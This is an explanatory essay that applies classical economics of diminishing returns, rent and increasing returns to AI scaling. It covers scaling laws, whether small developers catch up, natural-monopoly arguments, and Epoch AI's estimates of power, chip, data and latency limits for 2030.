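# Diminishing returns to AI scaling as data, hardware and sites become scarce

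## What diminishing returns means, and why rising costs can divide a market

AI scaling means building more capable AI systems by using more data, more computing power (compute), and more of the chips, electricity, land and buildings that provide the compute. By early 2026, AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The report lists shortages of data or energy among the things that could slow progress before 2030.

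Whether this spending keeps paying off depends partly on diminishing returns. An input has diminishing returns when each further unit adds less output than the one before. The idea is about two centuries old and comes from farming. In AI, people use the phrase for two different things, which have different consequences for costs and competition.

The systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer runs text through the model in small fragments called tokens, often parts of words, and the model predicts each next token. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model to answer people's requests. A developer pays for a training run once, however many customers the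 model later has, but every request uses additional chip time and electricity. Inference has also become a way to get better answers. Bengio and colleagues describe "inference-time scaling", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and report especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### A flattening curve and dearer inputs

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the approach to Kaplan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that loss falls in a regular way as model size, data and compute grow. The formula is a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the reducible loss (the part that more compute can still remove) by the same proportion. In the table below, which uses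 made-up round numbers, every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss.

| Units of compute | Reducible loss | Fall since the row above | Fall per added unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | | |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 0.00014 |

Each step removes four-fifths as much loss as the step before and takes ten times as much added compute, so the gain per unit of compute falls by a factor of 12.5 every time. This decline comes from the shape of the curve and begins in the first row. It doesn't depend on scarcity, since the thousandth unit of compute is as good as the first and could cost the same.

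This makes "scaling has hit diminishing returns" an ambiguous complaint. The note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* suggests that in these debates the phrase means results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a model that performs as those laws predict is no cause for alarm, even if it used ten times as much compute as its predecessor. Loss also measures only prediction, so a given fall in loss doesn't show how much the improvement is worth to a customer.

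The other claim is that each additional unit of input costs more or does less, because developers use the cheapest power, the best sites and the cleanest data first. This could happen without the flattening that the scaling formula predicts, and vice versa.

The two effects multiply, because the improvement per dollar is the improvement per unit of compute divided by the price of a unit. In the table, the gain per unit falls 12.5-fold at each step. If the price of compute doubled over the same step, the gain per dollar would fall 25-fold. If the price dropped to a tenth, the gain per dollar would fall by only a fifth. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) bases its argument on this relationship. It argues that scaling laws describe "logical compute", which leaves out most of the detail of how anyone supplies it. Supplying that compute is a growing burden in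 practice, and scaling stays active only if improvements in hardware, algorithms and systems keep doubling efficiency. The paper concedes that these doublings have no agreed pace comparable to Moore's law, the old rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

A badly balanced mix of inputs can look like either effect. In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, the economist Alfred Marshall described a farmer who ploughs the same field repeatedly but gives it little or no manure. The extra ploughing soon adds almost nothing, but the farmer can fix that by moving money from ploughing to manure. Marshall warned that this has little in common with a whole country running short of good land. A developer who keeps enlarging a model without giving it more data is in roughly the same position as the farmer, and disappointing results from such a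 model would be weak evidence of scarcity.

### Ricardo's land

David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) gives the classic account of inputs that get worse as use grows. Ricardo supposes three grades of land. With the same labour and capital, No. 1 yields 100 quarters of corn (a quarter was a measure of grain), No. 2 yields 90 and No. 3 yields 80. While good land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once the population needs more corn than No. 1 can grow, farmers start using No. 2 as well, and the owners of No. 1 can charge 10 quarters, because a farmer does equally well paying 10 for the better land or nothing for the worse. When farmers start using No. 3, the rent of No. 1 rises to 20 quarters and the owners of No. 2 can charge 10. Rent in this sense is what the owner of a scarce input earns above what is needed to keep it in use.

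Farmers can also work the old land harder. In Ricardo's figures, a second £1,000 spent on No. 1 adds 85 quarters, and a third adds 75. A farmer with all these options would take the 100 quarters first, then 90, 85, 80 and 75, switching between new land and old to take the best option left. Similarly, a company short of electricity can build at a worse site or try to get more computing out of the site it has.

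Two of Ricardo's conclusions also apply to other scarce inputs. First, the price of corn depends on the cost of growing the last and most expensive part of the harvest, so high rents result from high corn prices. If every landlord gave up his rent, corn would cost just as much and some farmers would keep the money. Second, improvements lower rents. If better methods allow No. 1 and No. 2 to feed everyone, No. 3 drops out of use, and the rent of No. 1 falls from 20 quarters back to 10. Ricardo expected this fall to be temporary, because cheaper food would in time lead to a larger population, which would bring No. 3 back into use and restore the old rents.

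Power, sites and factory capacity fit this description fairly well, but data fit it less well because a text remains available to other developers after one has trained on it.

### Norway's rivers

In *Increasing Returns*, Brian Arthur applies the same reasoning to a market with two rival products. Norway has a limited number of good hydroelectric sites. Once power companies have used them, hydro energy becomes more costly, so hydro and petroleum share the market.

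A simple example shows where the split comes from. Suppose buyers want 10 units of power at any price. The marginal cost of hydro (the cost of producing one more unit) is 2 + q, where q is the amount of hydro already in use. It starts at 2 on the best river and rises by 1 with each unit. Power from oil costs 6 a unit in any amount. Hydro is cheaper until 2 + q = 6, or q = 4, so dams supply 4 units and oil-fired plants supply the other 6. The price is 6 because buyers need oil for the last units and nobody will sell those for less. Dam owners receive 4 × 6 = 24. Their costs rise evenly from 2 to 6 a unit, averaging 4, so the 4 units cost them 16 in total and the remaining 8 is rent.

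If demand doubles to 20 units, hydro still supplies 4, so its share drops from 40% to 20%. If oil disappears and buyers still insist on 10 units, the last unit of hydro costs 12, the price rises to 12, and the rent rises from 8 to 50. An inferior alternative therefore keeps rents down. Marshall made the same point about land, arguing that flooding the poor land would raise rents on the good land.

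Whether rising costs divide a market depends mostly on how steeply they rise. If the marginal cost of hydro is 2 + 0.4q, it reaches the rival's cost of 6 only at q = 10, so hydro supplies the whole market even though its costs rise throughout. Rising cost divides a market only when it reaches the rival's cost before the leader has met the whole demand. An input's price can therefore rise enough to hurt the leader but not enough to let a rival in.

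### When a lead feeds on itself

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out a small model that covers both diminishing returns and the opposite case, in which getting ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Arthur was mainly interested in the second case. In the model, customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts technology A or technology B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

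Suppose an A-lover initially gets a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and a B-lover gets the reverse. In the first case, each adoption lowers the technology's benefit to later customers by 0.1, as happens when good dam sites run out. If A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, even A-lovers do better with B, so everyone picks B until the lead falls back to 20. Since the lead can't grow much past 20 while the total number of adopters keeps growing, the shares settle near half each. In the second case, each adoption raises the benefit by 0.1 because users and engineers learn from experience. Once A is more than 20 ahead, even B-lovers choose A, which adds to its lead, so B never gains another customer.

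In the version with rising benefits, even someone who knew all the tastes and costs could not predict the winner, because it depends on who happened to adopt early. The winner may be the worse technology, and a small subsidy to the loser will not reverse the outcome. Arthur expected most methods of power generation to behave like the version with falling benefits, because they depend heavily on inputs that become more expensive with use. He also found that the market can avoid lock-in, and both technologies can survive, if the gains from adoption eventually level off. This matters for AI because the advantages of being large may not keep growing at every size.

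*Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996), an article for managers, gives three reasons why high technology often has increasing returns. Some products become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Users who have learned one system are reluctant to learn another. Development costs are large compared with the cost of each copy. By Arthur's figures, the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one cost $3, so the average cost was $53 a copy for a million copies and $4 a copy for 50 million. Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale.

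Arthur wrote that a lock-in lasts only as long as its wave of technology, and that both kinds of returns operate in every industry. An AI developer has both. Training is like the first Windows disk, a large cost that can be spread over more customers. Inference is more like power generation, since each answer takes chips and electricity.

### Whose costs rise

Two technologies share the market in the Norwegian example, but this does not mean that several firms do. One company could own every dam and every oil-fired plant and run them in the same 4-to-6 proportion because that is cheapest, leaving buyers with a single seller. Arthur's 1983 model has the same limit because he assumed that anyone may adopt either technology and that no owner sets its price or plans a strategy.

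Rising costs hold back a leading firm only if they rise with that firm's own output, as they do in the coffee example from Arthur's 1996 article. A plantation that expands must eventually plant land less suited to coffee, which raises its costs. A smaller plantation with good land to spare does not face the same increase. Each grower stops expanding at its own limit, so many growers survive.

Scarcity raises costs without dividing the market, however, if every firm buys the scarce input in one market at one price. Suppose two AI developers buy the same chips. The leader needs 1 chip to provide a unit of service, and the follower, whose software is less efficient, needs 1.5. When a chip costs 4, their costs per unit are 4 and 6. If scarcity pushes the price of a chip to 8, their costs rise to 8 and 12, and the gap between them doubles from 2 to 4. Customers may buy less AI at these prices,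 but they have no new reason to buy it from the follower.

Real buyers fall partly on both sides of this line. A developer large enough to move the market price has some reason to hold back. If it already buys 6 chips, and buying a seventh raises the price of every chip by 1, the seventh costs it the new price plus 6 more, 1 for each of the other chips. A small rival that adds one chip raises the price just as much but pays the increase on far fewer chips. This difference gives the smaller firm some protection, though it also pays the higher price that the large firm's orders have caused.

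The terms for this distinction come from Marshall, who applied them to falling costs. Internal economies are savings that depend on a firm's own size, organisation and management. External economies come from the growth of the whole industry, through things like trained workers and specialised suppliers, and a small firm can benefit from them as well as a large one. Rising costs can be divided in the same way. The coffee grower's poorer land is internal to the plantation, while a higher price for chips is external to any one buyer.

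He also thought both tendencies usually operate together. He wrote that nature's part in production tends towards diminishing returns, while the human part tends towards increasing returns through better organisation. In his example, as blanket output grows, wool may become harder to produce by about as much as weaving becomes easier, so the cost of a blanket stays the same. A forecast of AI costs that considers only electricity, or only better software, omits one of these two tendencies.

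Arthur credits Marshall with the speculation that, where internal economies are strong, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". The phrase comes from a footnote in Marshall's book, where he presents it as the conclusion that follows from the French economist Cournot's premises, and as an example of how abstract reasoning about a single firm can mislead. Marshall himself compared firms to trees in a forest, which tower over their neighbours for a time before younger rivals overtake them, because he thought firms declined as their founders aged. He allowed that if a founder's energy lasted a hundred years, that man and one or two like him would divide the whole trade between them. He also noticed that the large joint-stock companies of his day "often stagnate, but do not readily die". Today's AI developers are companies of that kind or parts of them, so the ageing of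 founders is a weak reason to expect the leading firms to be replaced.

In 1926 the Italian economist Piero Sraffa asked when an industry's costs rise with its own output because some input is in fixed supply. If the industry uses a small part of that input, it can draw more away from other industries and its costs hardly change. If it uses a large part, its growth raises costs for every other industry that needs the same input. The textbook case, in which one product's costs rise and nothing else changes, therefore requires a product that uses all of some input. A component used only in AI chips would come close to that case, but electricity would not, because households and factories buy from the same grid.

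Sraffa also argued that a market can stay divided for years without any scarcity. Most manufacturers, he observed, could produce more at a lower unit cost and would gladly do so. But they cannot sell more without cutting the price or spending heavily on marketing, because each firm's customers prefer it to the others out of habit, trust, location or taste. If several AI developers go on selling side by side, their number alone therefore doesn't show that costs are rising, since they may instead have loyal or specialised customers.

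Historians of economics still argue about what Marshall intended. Hart (2021) holds that Sraffa, and later George Stigler, were wrong to treat external economies as Marshall's device for reconciling competition with falling costs, and that Marshall's account of industry was fundamentally evolutionary. This dispute over how to read Marshall does not affect the distinction between a cost that rises with one firm's output and a cost that rises for everybody.

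### Lasting scarcity and passing shortages

An input can be expensive because its supply is slow to grow, even if it isn't scarce in Ricardo's sense. Marshall distinguished the possibilities by imagining a shower of meteorites. In the first version, a few thousand stones harder than diamond fall in one place, people pick up all of them, and nobody can ever find another. The owners' income then depends only on the demand for the stones and their number, which makes it rent in the strictest sense. In the second version, the stones are scattered, and people search until the expected find only just covers the cost of searching. In the last version, the stones are brittle, but an inexhaustible store provides replacements quickly at a steady cost. A jump in demand then barely moves the price, and the owners earn ordinary interest on what they paid.

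Most equipment lies between these extremes. When demand jumps and new supply takes time, owners of existing machines can earn far more than the machines would cost to replace. Marshall called such income a quasi-rent. It behaves like a rent while the stock of machines is fixed, but it attracts investment in new machines, which ends the high earnings. He compared the process to a safety valve held shut by the cost of production. Once expected earnings exceed that cost, the valve opens and new supplies come in. He added that quasi-rent on old investments shades gradually into ordinary interest on new ones.

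When demand rises, a price can go up at first and fall later. Marshall imagined a sudden fashion for aneroids (barometers that work without liquid) in the shape of a watch. Manufacturers have to bring in expensive workers with no training for the job and waste a good deal of effort, so the price rises. If the fashion lasts, workers acquire the skill, specialised machinery takes over much of the handwork, and the price ends up far lower. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that the costs of aneroids rise with output.

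An AI chip may be expensive because its supply is fixed or because manufacturers haven't yet made enough to meet demand, and its price in a year of surging demand doesn't show which. More useful evidence is whether high prices lead to new factories, how long those take to build, and what chips cost after they open. Valleys with unusually good rivers are closer to being fixed in supply, because no price will produce another one, though a high enough price may produce a substitute.

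The length of a shortage also matters, especially where being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. Suppose chips are scarce for two years and one developer has secured most of the supply. If its product improves with use, as in Arthur's version with rising benefits, the developer may win customers in those two years that its rivals cannot win back when chips are plentiful again.

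## The view that returns fall and rivals catch up

If each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before, a company that outspends its rivals gets less and less for the extra money. Its rivals also benefit from improvements in chips and methods that the whole field shares. On this view, AI capability spreads to many developers even if nobody runs short of chips, power or land. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) give the most explicit version in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, where "meek" models are those whose developers have small budgets.

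### A gap that widens and then closes

The paper starts from a scaling law for language models:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The first term is the reducible loss, and the 1.7 is loss that more compute cannot remove. Since 10^(−0.155) is 0.70, each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Increasing C from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers the loss by 0.043, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.030.

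The paper then compares two developers who start at the same level. The small one spends $1,000 on training every year. The large one raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, a rate based on the past growth of the largest training runs. Each year, both get hardware that does 1.4 times as much per dollar and algorithms that make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year on a flat budget, while the large developer's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold.

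If C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start (about 10^20 operations), the gap in loss after t years is

gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

The 1.7 has cancelled out because both developers face it. Both start with a reducible loss of 0.85. Since 3.92^(−0.155) is 0.81 and 14^(−0.155) is 0.66, the formula simplifies to

gap = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

The small developer removes 19% of its remaining reducible loss each year, and the large one removes 34%. The table covers both developers over ten years.

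| Year | Large developer's spending | Reducible loss, small developer | Reducible loss, large developer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap widens at first because the large developer improves faster. It closes later because the large developer has little reducible loss left to remove, while the small one still has plenty. The turn comes when the small developer has about twice as much left as the large one. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date:

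t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

This period starts when the small budget was still enough to train one of the best models in the world. The paper puts that date at 2017 for a budget of $1,000.

The estimate of 3.3 years to the peak depends heavily on the curve's exponent. With the flatter curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, the peak comes after nine or ten years. The estimate is less sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the yearly gain from better algorithms and data at about 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Across that range, the peak comes after one to four years.

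Spending can't keep growing as it does in the table for long. By year 20 it would reach $113 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output. But in this model, the lead would still shrink if spending stopped growing. With both budgets flat, each developer would remove 19% of its reducible loss each year, so the gap between them would also shrink by 19% a year.

### What a smaller gap is worth

Customers care about how useful a model is, so the argument has to connect loss to usefulness. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson do this in several ways. On a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the large developer reaches the maximum score first and the small one reaches it later. A lead lasts longer on jobs that need several correct answers in a row. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the gap is 10 points on one question,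 but 26 points on getting five in a row right (59% against 33%).

The paper also calculates how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 at the peak and 30 in year ten. The models do become harder to tell apart, as the paper says, but an ideal judge would still need only a sentence or two in year ten, while a human judge would need far more.

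In the first of the paper's two sets of data, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens rapidly narrowed the gap with the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The paper's theory predicts this because it assumes that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls at least 9-fold a year, so a customer with a fixed budget can soon afford a model close to the best. The data are good evidence that capability becomes cheap to use, but weaker evidence that many firms supply it, because the same company can make both the cheap model and the expensive one.

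The second part concerns training, which bears more directly on rivals. Few developers publish their training compute, so the authors used parameter counts as a rough substitute and compared small models with the best ones. They call the result "inconclusive". Tentatively, the gap looked constant or growing, and its largest value, in 2023 and 2024, was outside the theory's forecast path. For models with 7 billion parameters, the theory puts the peak around 2027, so a gap that was still growing in 2025 doesn't refute it. But the claim that small developers will catch up in training rested on the formula and had little support yet from past data.

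### Why followers might prevent a monopoly

Some legal scholars have drawn the opposite conclusion from the cost of training. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) point to traits of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Goldstein and Salib (2026) replied in the *Minnesota Law Review* in April with *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, which gives three structural reasons to doubt that AI is one.

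Their main reason is that building the best model is very expensive, while fast followers can build one nearly as good a little later for far less money, because capability rises slowly with compute and training methods keep improving. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. The essay compares this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so an early line would have given its owner little protection from competitors.

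The DeepSeek case fits the rates in *Meek Models* fairly well. If costs fall 3.92-fold a year, a twentyfold saving takes 26 months, and V3 came 21 months after GPT-4. The $5 million figure excludes the research that led to the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes such costs, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without redoing the research. Their claim that a model as good as the leader's is cheap six months later is harder to support, because the price only halves in that time at the same rates. A developer that wants to catch up faster has to accept a somewhat worse model or learn from the leader's, which is called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI give, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

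The second reason concerns network effects, where a product gets better as more people use it. Critics of the industry worry that a popular chatbot collects more user data, improves, and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems with checkable answers, which engineers can build without users. They concede that user data could matter again if models start to learn jobs such as an electrician's by directing people through them.

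Their third reason is that some market power may be useful. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from their inventions. A few leading developers earn high profits for a while, followers compete the profits away, and the leaders have to innovate again. This argument is a reason to tolerate a concentrated market, not evidence that the market will stay open. It is also in tension with fast following, because if followers catch up before a leader has earned back its training costs, the leader has less reason to train the next model, and the followers then have less to copy.

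In the essay's hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and takes in more than $10 billion. The authors conclude that training costs are too small, compared with the market, to shut rivals out.

By the strict definition, though, these figures still describe a natural monopoly. If running costs rise in step with use, one firm can serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms that each train a model need $7 billion. That is a sixth more, a modest price for competition. A small rival with a tenth of the customers and its own $1 billion model spends $1.5 billion, which is two and a half times as much per customer as the single firm. If it can train an acceptable model for $100 million, it spends $600 million, and its cost per customer is the same as the single firm's. The argument therefore depends on how much less followers can spend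 on training and how much quality they give up by doing so.

Goldstein and Salib limit their claim to the market for models. They say the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, and they take no position on how those markets will develop.

### Skills without a ceiling

The formula in *Meek Models* describes a model learning to predict text from a fixed source. Predicting such text requires a limited range of skills, so the best models gradually run out of things to learn and the others catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether this holds for reinforcement learning, or for training on text that models generate themselves. Models trained in these ways can learn things that no human text contains, and there may be no shared limit for the others to reach. This weakens the combined case, because Goldstein and Salib rely on the same shift to reinforcement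 learning when they dismiss user data.

The paper's other exception is competition. In a race, a tiny difference in speed decides who wins, and a developer whose compute keeps growing faster than its opponents' might pull further ahead. The paper adds that returns may fall again when both sides are close to perfect play.

In a follow-up from the same group at MIT, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make these exceptions precise. They prove that two developers' results always converge on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, as long as both keep gaining compute exponentially. On a measure with no upper limit, the results converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows so slowly that, in base 10, it rises only from 1 to 2 as compute goes from 10^10 to 10^100 operations.

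The length of the tasks a model can finish has no upper limit. If each step of a task fails with probability e, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/e steps. Suppose e falls in proportion to the reducible loss. When the gap in loss peaks, after 3.3 years, the large developer's model can handle tasks about twice as long as the small developer's. In year ten it can handle tasks seven times as long, although the gap in loss has shrunk by more than half. The ratio of task lengths then keeps growing by 22% a year for as long as spending keeps growing.

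Which of the two measures is right depends on the purpose. Fogelson and colleagues describe a software engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. That engineer will eventually find cheap models as good as expensive ones, but an engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep noticing the difference. In chess, any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so better programs no longer matter for beating humans. Fogelson and colleagues expect capability to concentrate in some fields and spread in others.

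### Who gets the efficiency gains

The small developer in *Meek Models* improves only because hardware and algorithms improve for everyone. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, the small developer falls further behind. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for signs of such secrets in the scores and training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold over the period. Differences between developers were larger, with some up to 61 times as efficient as others.

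These private methods mostly helped companies build small models cheaply. Among the top models, greater compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. So secrecy doesn't seem to keep followers from the top, but Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without comparable access to compute will probably fall behind there. Many of the compute figures for large private models are outside estimates, though the main result held without them. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

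A more serious problem is that a published method may help a large developer more than a small one. The 2.8-fold yearly gain in *Meek Models* comes from earlier research that implied a 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that improvement by training small models with and without the best-known innovations. Together, the innovations improved efficiency less than tenfold.

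They traced much of the rest to the slope of the scaling curve. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017 and replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, reducible loss fell with compute to the power 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's compute saving grows with scale, nearly doubling for every tenfold increase in the compute that the LSTM uses. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving.

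The other large gain, another 3.7-fold at that scale, came from a better balance between model size and training data. These two changes make up 88% of the improvement that the authors could account for, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 operations, the decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

This changes the race between the two developers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses an earlier version of these results. It estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for training runs fixed at 10^18 operations, and every 7 months when compute grew as it did for leading models. Doubling every 13 months is a 1.9-fold gain each year. If the small developer's efficiency grows at that rate instead of 2.8-fold a year, and nothing else changes, the gap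 peaks at 0.30 instead of 0.20. After ten years it is still 0.17, about twice the figure in the table.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap still closes as long as shared progress never stops completely. But ten years is a long time for a gap to stay wide in a market where being ahead helps a company get further ahead, and the formula leaves out that effect.

The evidence on scale also has weaknesses. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and that the results were extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report that varying the difference between the slopes by a quarter moves their total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, although the same two changes still account for most of it. They also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference.

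Today's small developers already use Transformers, so whether the next improvements also favour scale matters more to them than the Transformer's past gains. Forethought think reinforcement learning probably does favour scale, because training can only strengthen successes that a model sometimes achieves, and small models rarely succeed at hard problems. They call the evidence suggestive.

Better data may have the opposite effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Anyone could have used these improvements. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from poor text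 too. Even so, the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 2.8 in *Meek Models*.

Past improvements may also have favoured large models because researchers were looking for methods that worked at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility, noting that developers were increasing compute throughout the period. If that is the reason, researchers who expected to stay on small budgets might find improvements that suit small models better.

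## The view that scarce inputs can be expanded or saved

On this view, scarcity raises costs and delays AI scaling but doesn't stop it. Companies can manufacture most of what scaling needs, though slowly, including chips, power plants, data centres and even some kinds of data. In Ricardo's account of farming, by contrast, farmers moved to worse land because nobody could make more of the best land.

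The argument relies on fast growth. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs quadruples every year, or doubles every six months. If a shortage doubles the compute needed for a given result, the result comes six months late. Even a tenfold increase delays it by only about 20 months. But this assumes that growth continues at the same pace. If scarcity slows the growth itself, the delay keeps getting longer.

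### Four ceilings for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 operations and were growing roughly fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would bring them to 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, released in 2019.

Epoch AI calculated separate ceilings for power, chips, data and latency (delays inside the training process). The ranges below are 80% intervals. Epoch assumed that a training run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get only about 10% to 40% of the available power or chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and a gigawatt (GW) can power roughly a million US homes.

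| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | The largest sites under discussion open on time |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | US data centre capacity grows 10% to 30% a year |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Chip production grows 30% to 100% a year |
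| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Images and video can supplement text |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Larger models can learn from more data in each step |

The central estimate for power starts with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity, which grows 15% a year to about 90 GW. Other uses take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The leading company has a third of that and devotes 80% of its share to one training run, so the run has 8 GW available. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 6 GW. Because the estimate subtracts other uses first, small changes in the growth rate greatly change the capacity left for AI. Total capacity reaches 71 GW at 10% annual growth, which leaves 11 GW for AI, and 119 GW at 20%, which leaves 59 GW.

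For chips, Epoch AI's central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 operations. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon was less of a problem, since the H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

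The data ceiling follows from a rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run on D tokens uses 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² operations. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 7.5 × 10^28 operations. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 820 trillion tokens, more than that text provides. Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, but this figure is very uncertain because Epoch AI's guesses for how many tokens one image is worth ranged from 2 to 290. The estimate left out synthetic data, which models generate.

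Epoch AI then took the tightest of these limits and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the limit most likely to be reached first, followed by chips. The training hardware would cost around $200 billion for a three-month run, or about half that for a six-month run.

### The latency limit

A model learns in steps. In each step it processes a batch of data, and the software then adjusts the parameters before the next batch begins. The data must also pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. More chips can share the work within a layer, but they have to exchange results before the next layer can start. The shortest possible training time is therefore

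time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

In Epoch AI's example, the delay is 120 microseconds per layer for each batch, and a batch has 60 million tokens. A model with nearly 700 trillion parameters would have almost 900 layers, so each batch would take just over a tenth of a second. Training would require about 220 million batches, which would take nine months and use about 6 × 10^31 operations. If the chips have to communicate between servers, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds and the ceiling falls to 7 × 10^30 operations, still far above 2 × 10^29.

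Training with larger batches takes fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra data in a batch adds little. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) extrapolates from newer experiments and estimates a useful batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large run, 18 times the earlier assumption. In the formula above, this would raise the ceiling almost a hundredfold, so latency is the least likely of the four limits to matter by 2030.

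### What changed in a year

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, mostly extrapolates trends. It forecasts training runs of 10^29 operations by 2030, about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report. Epoch AI produced both forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

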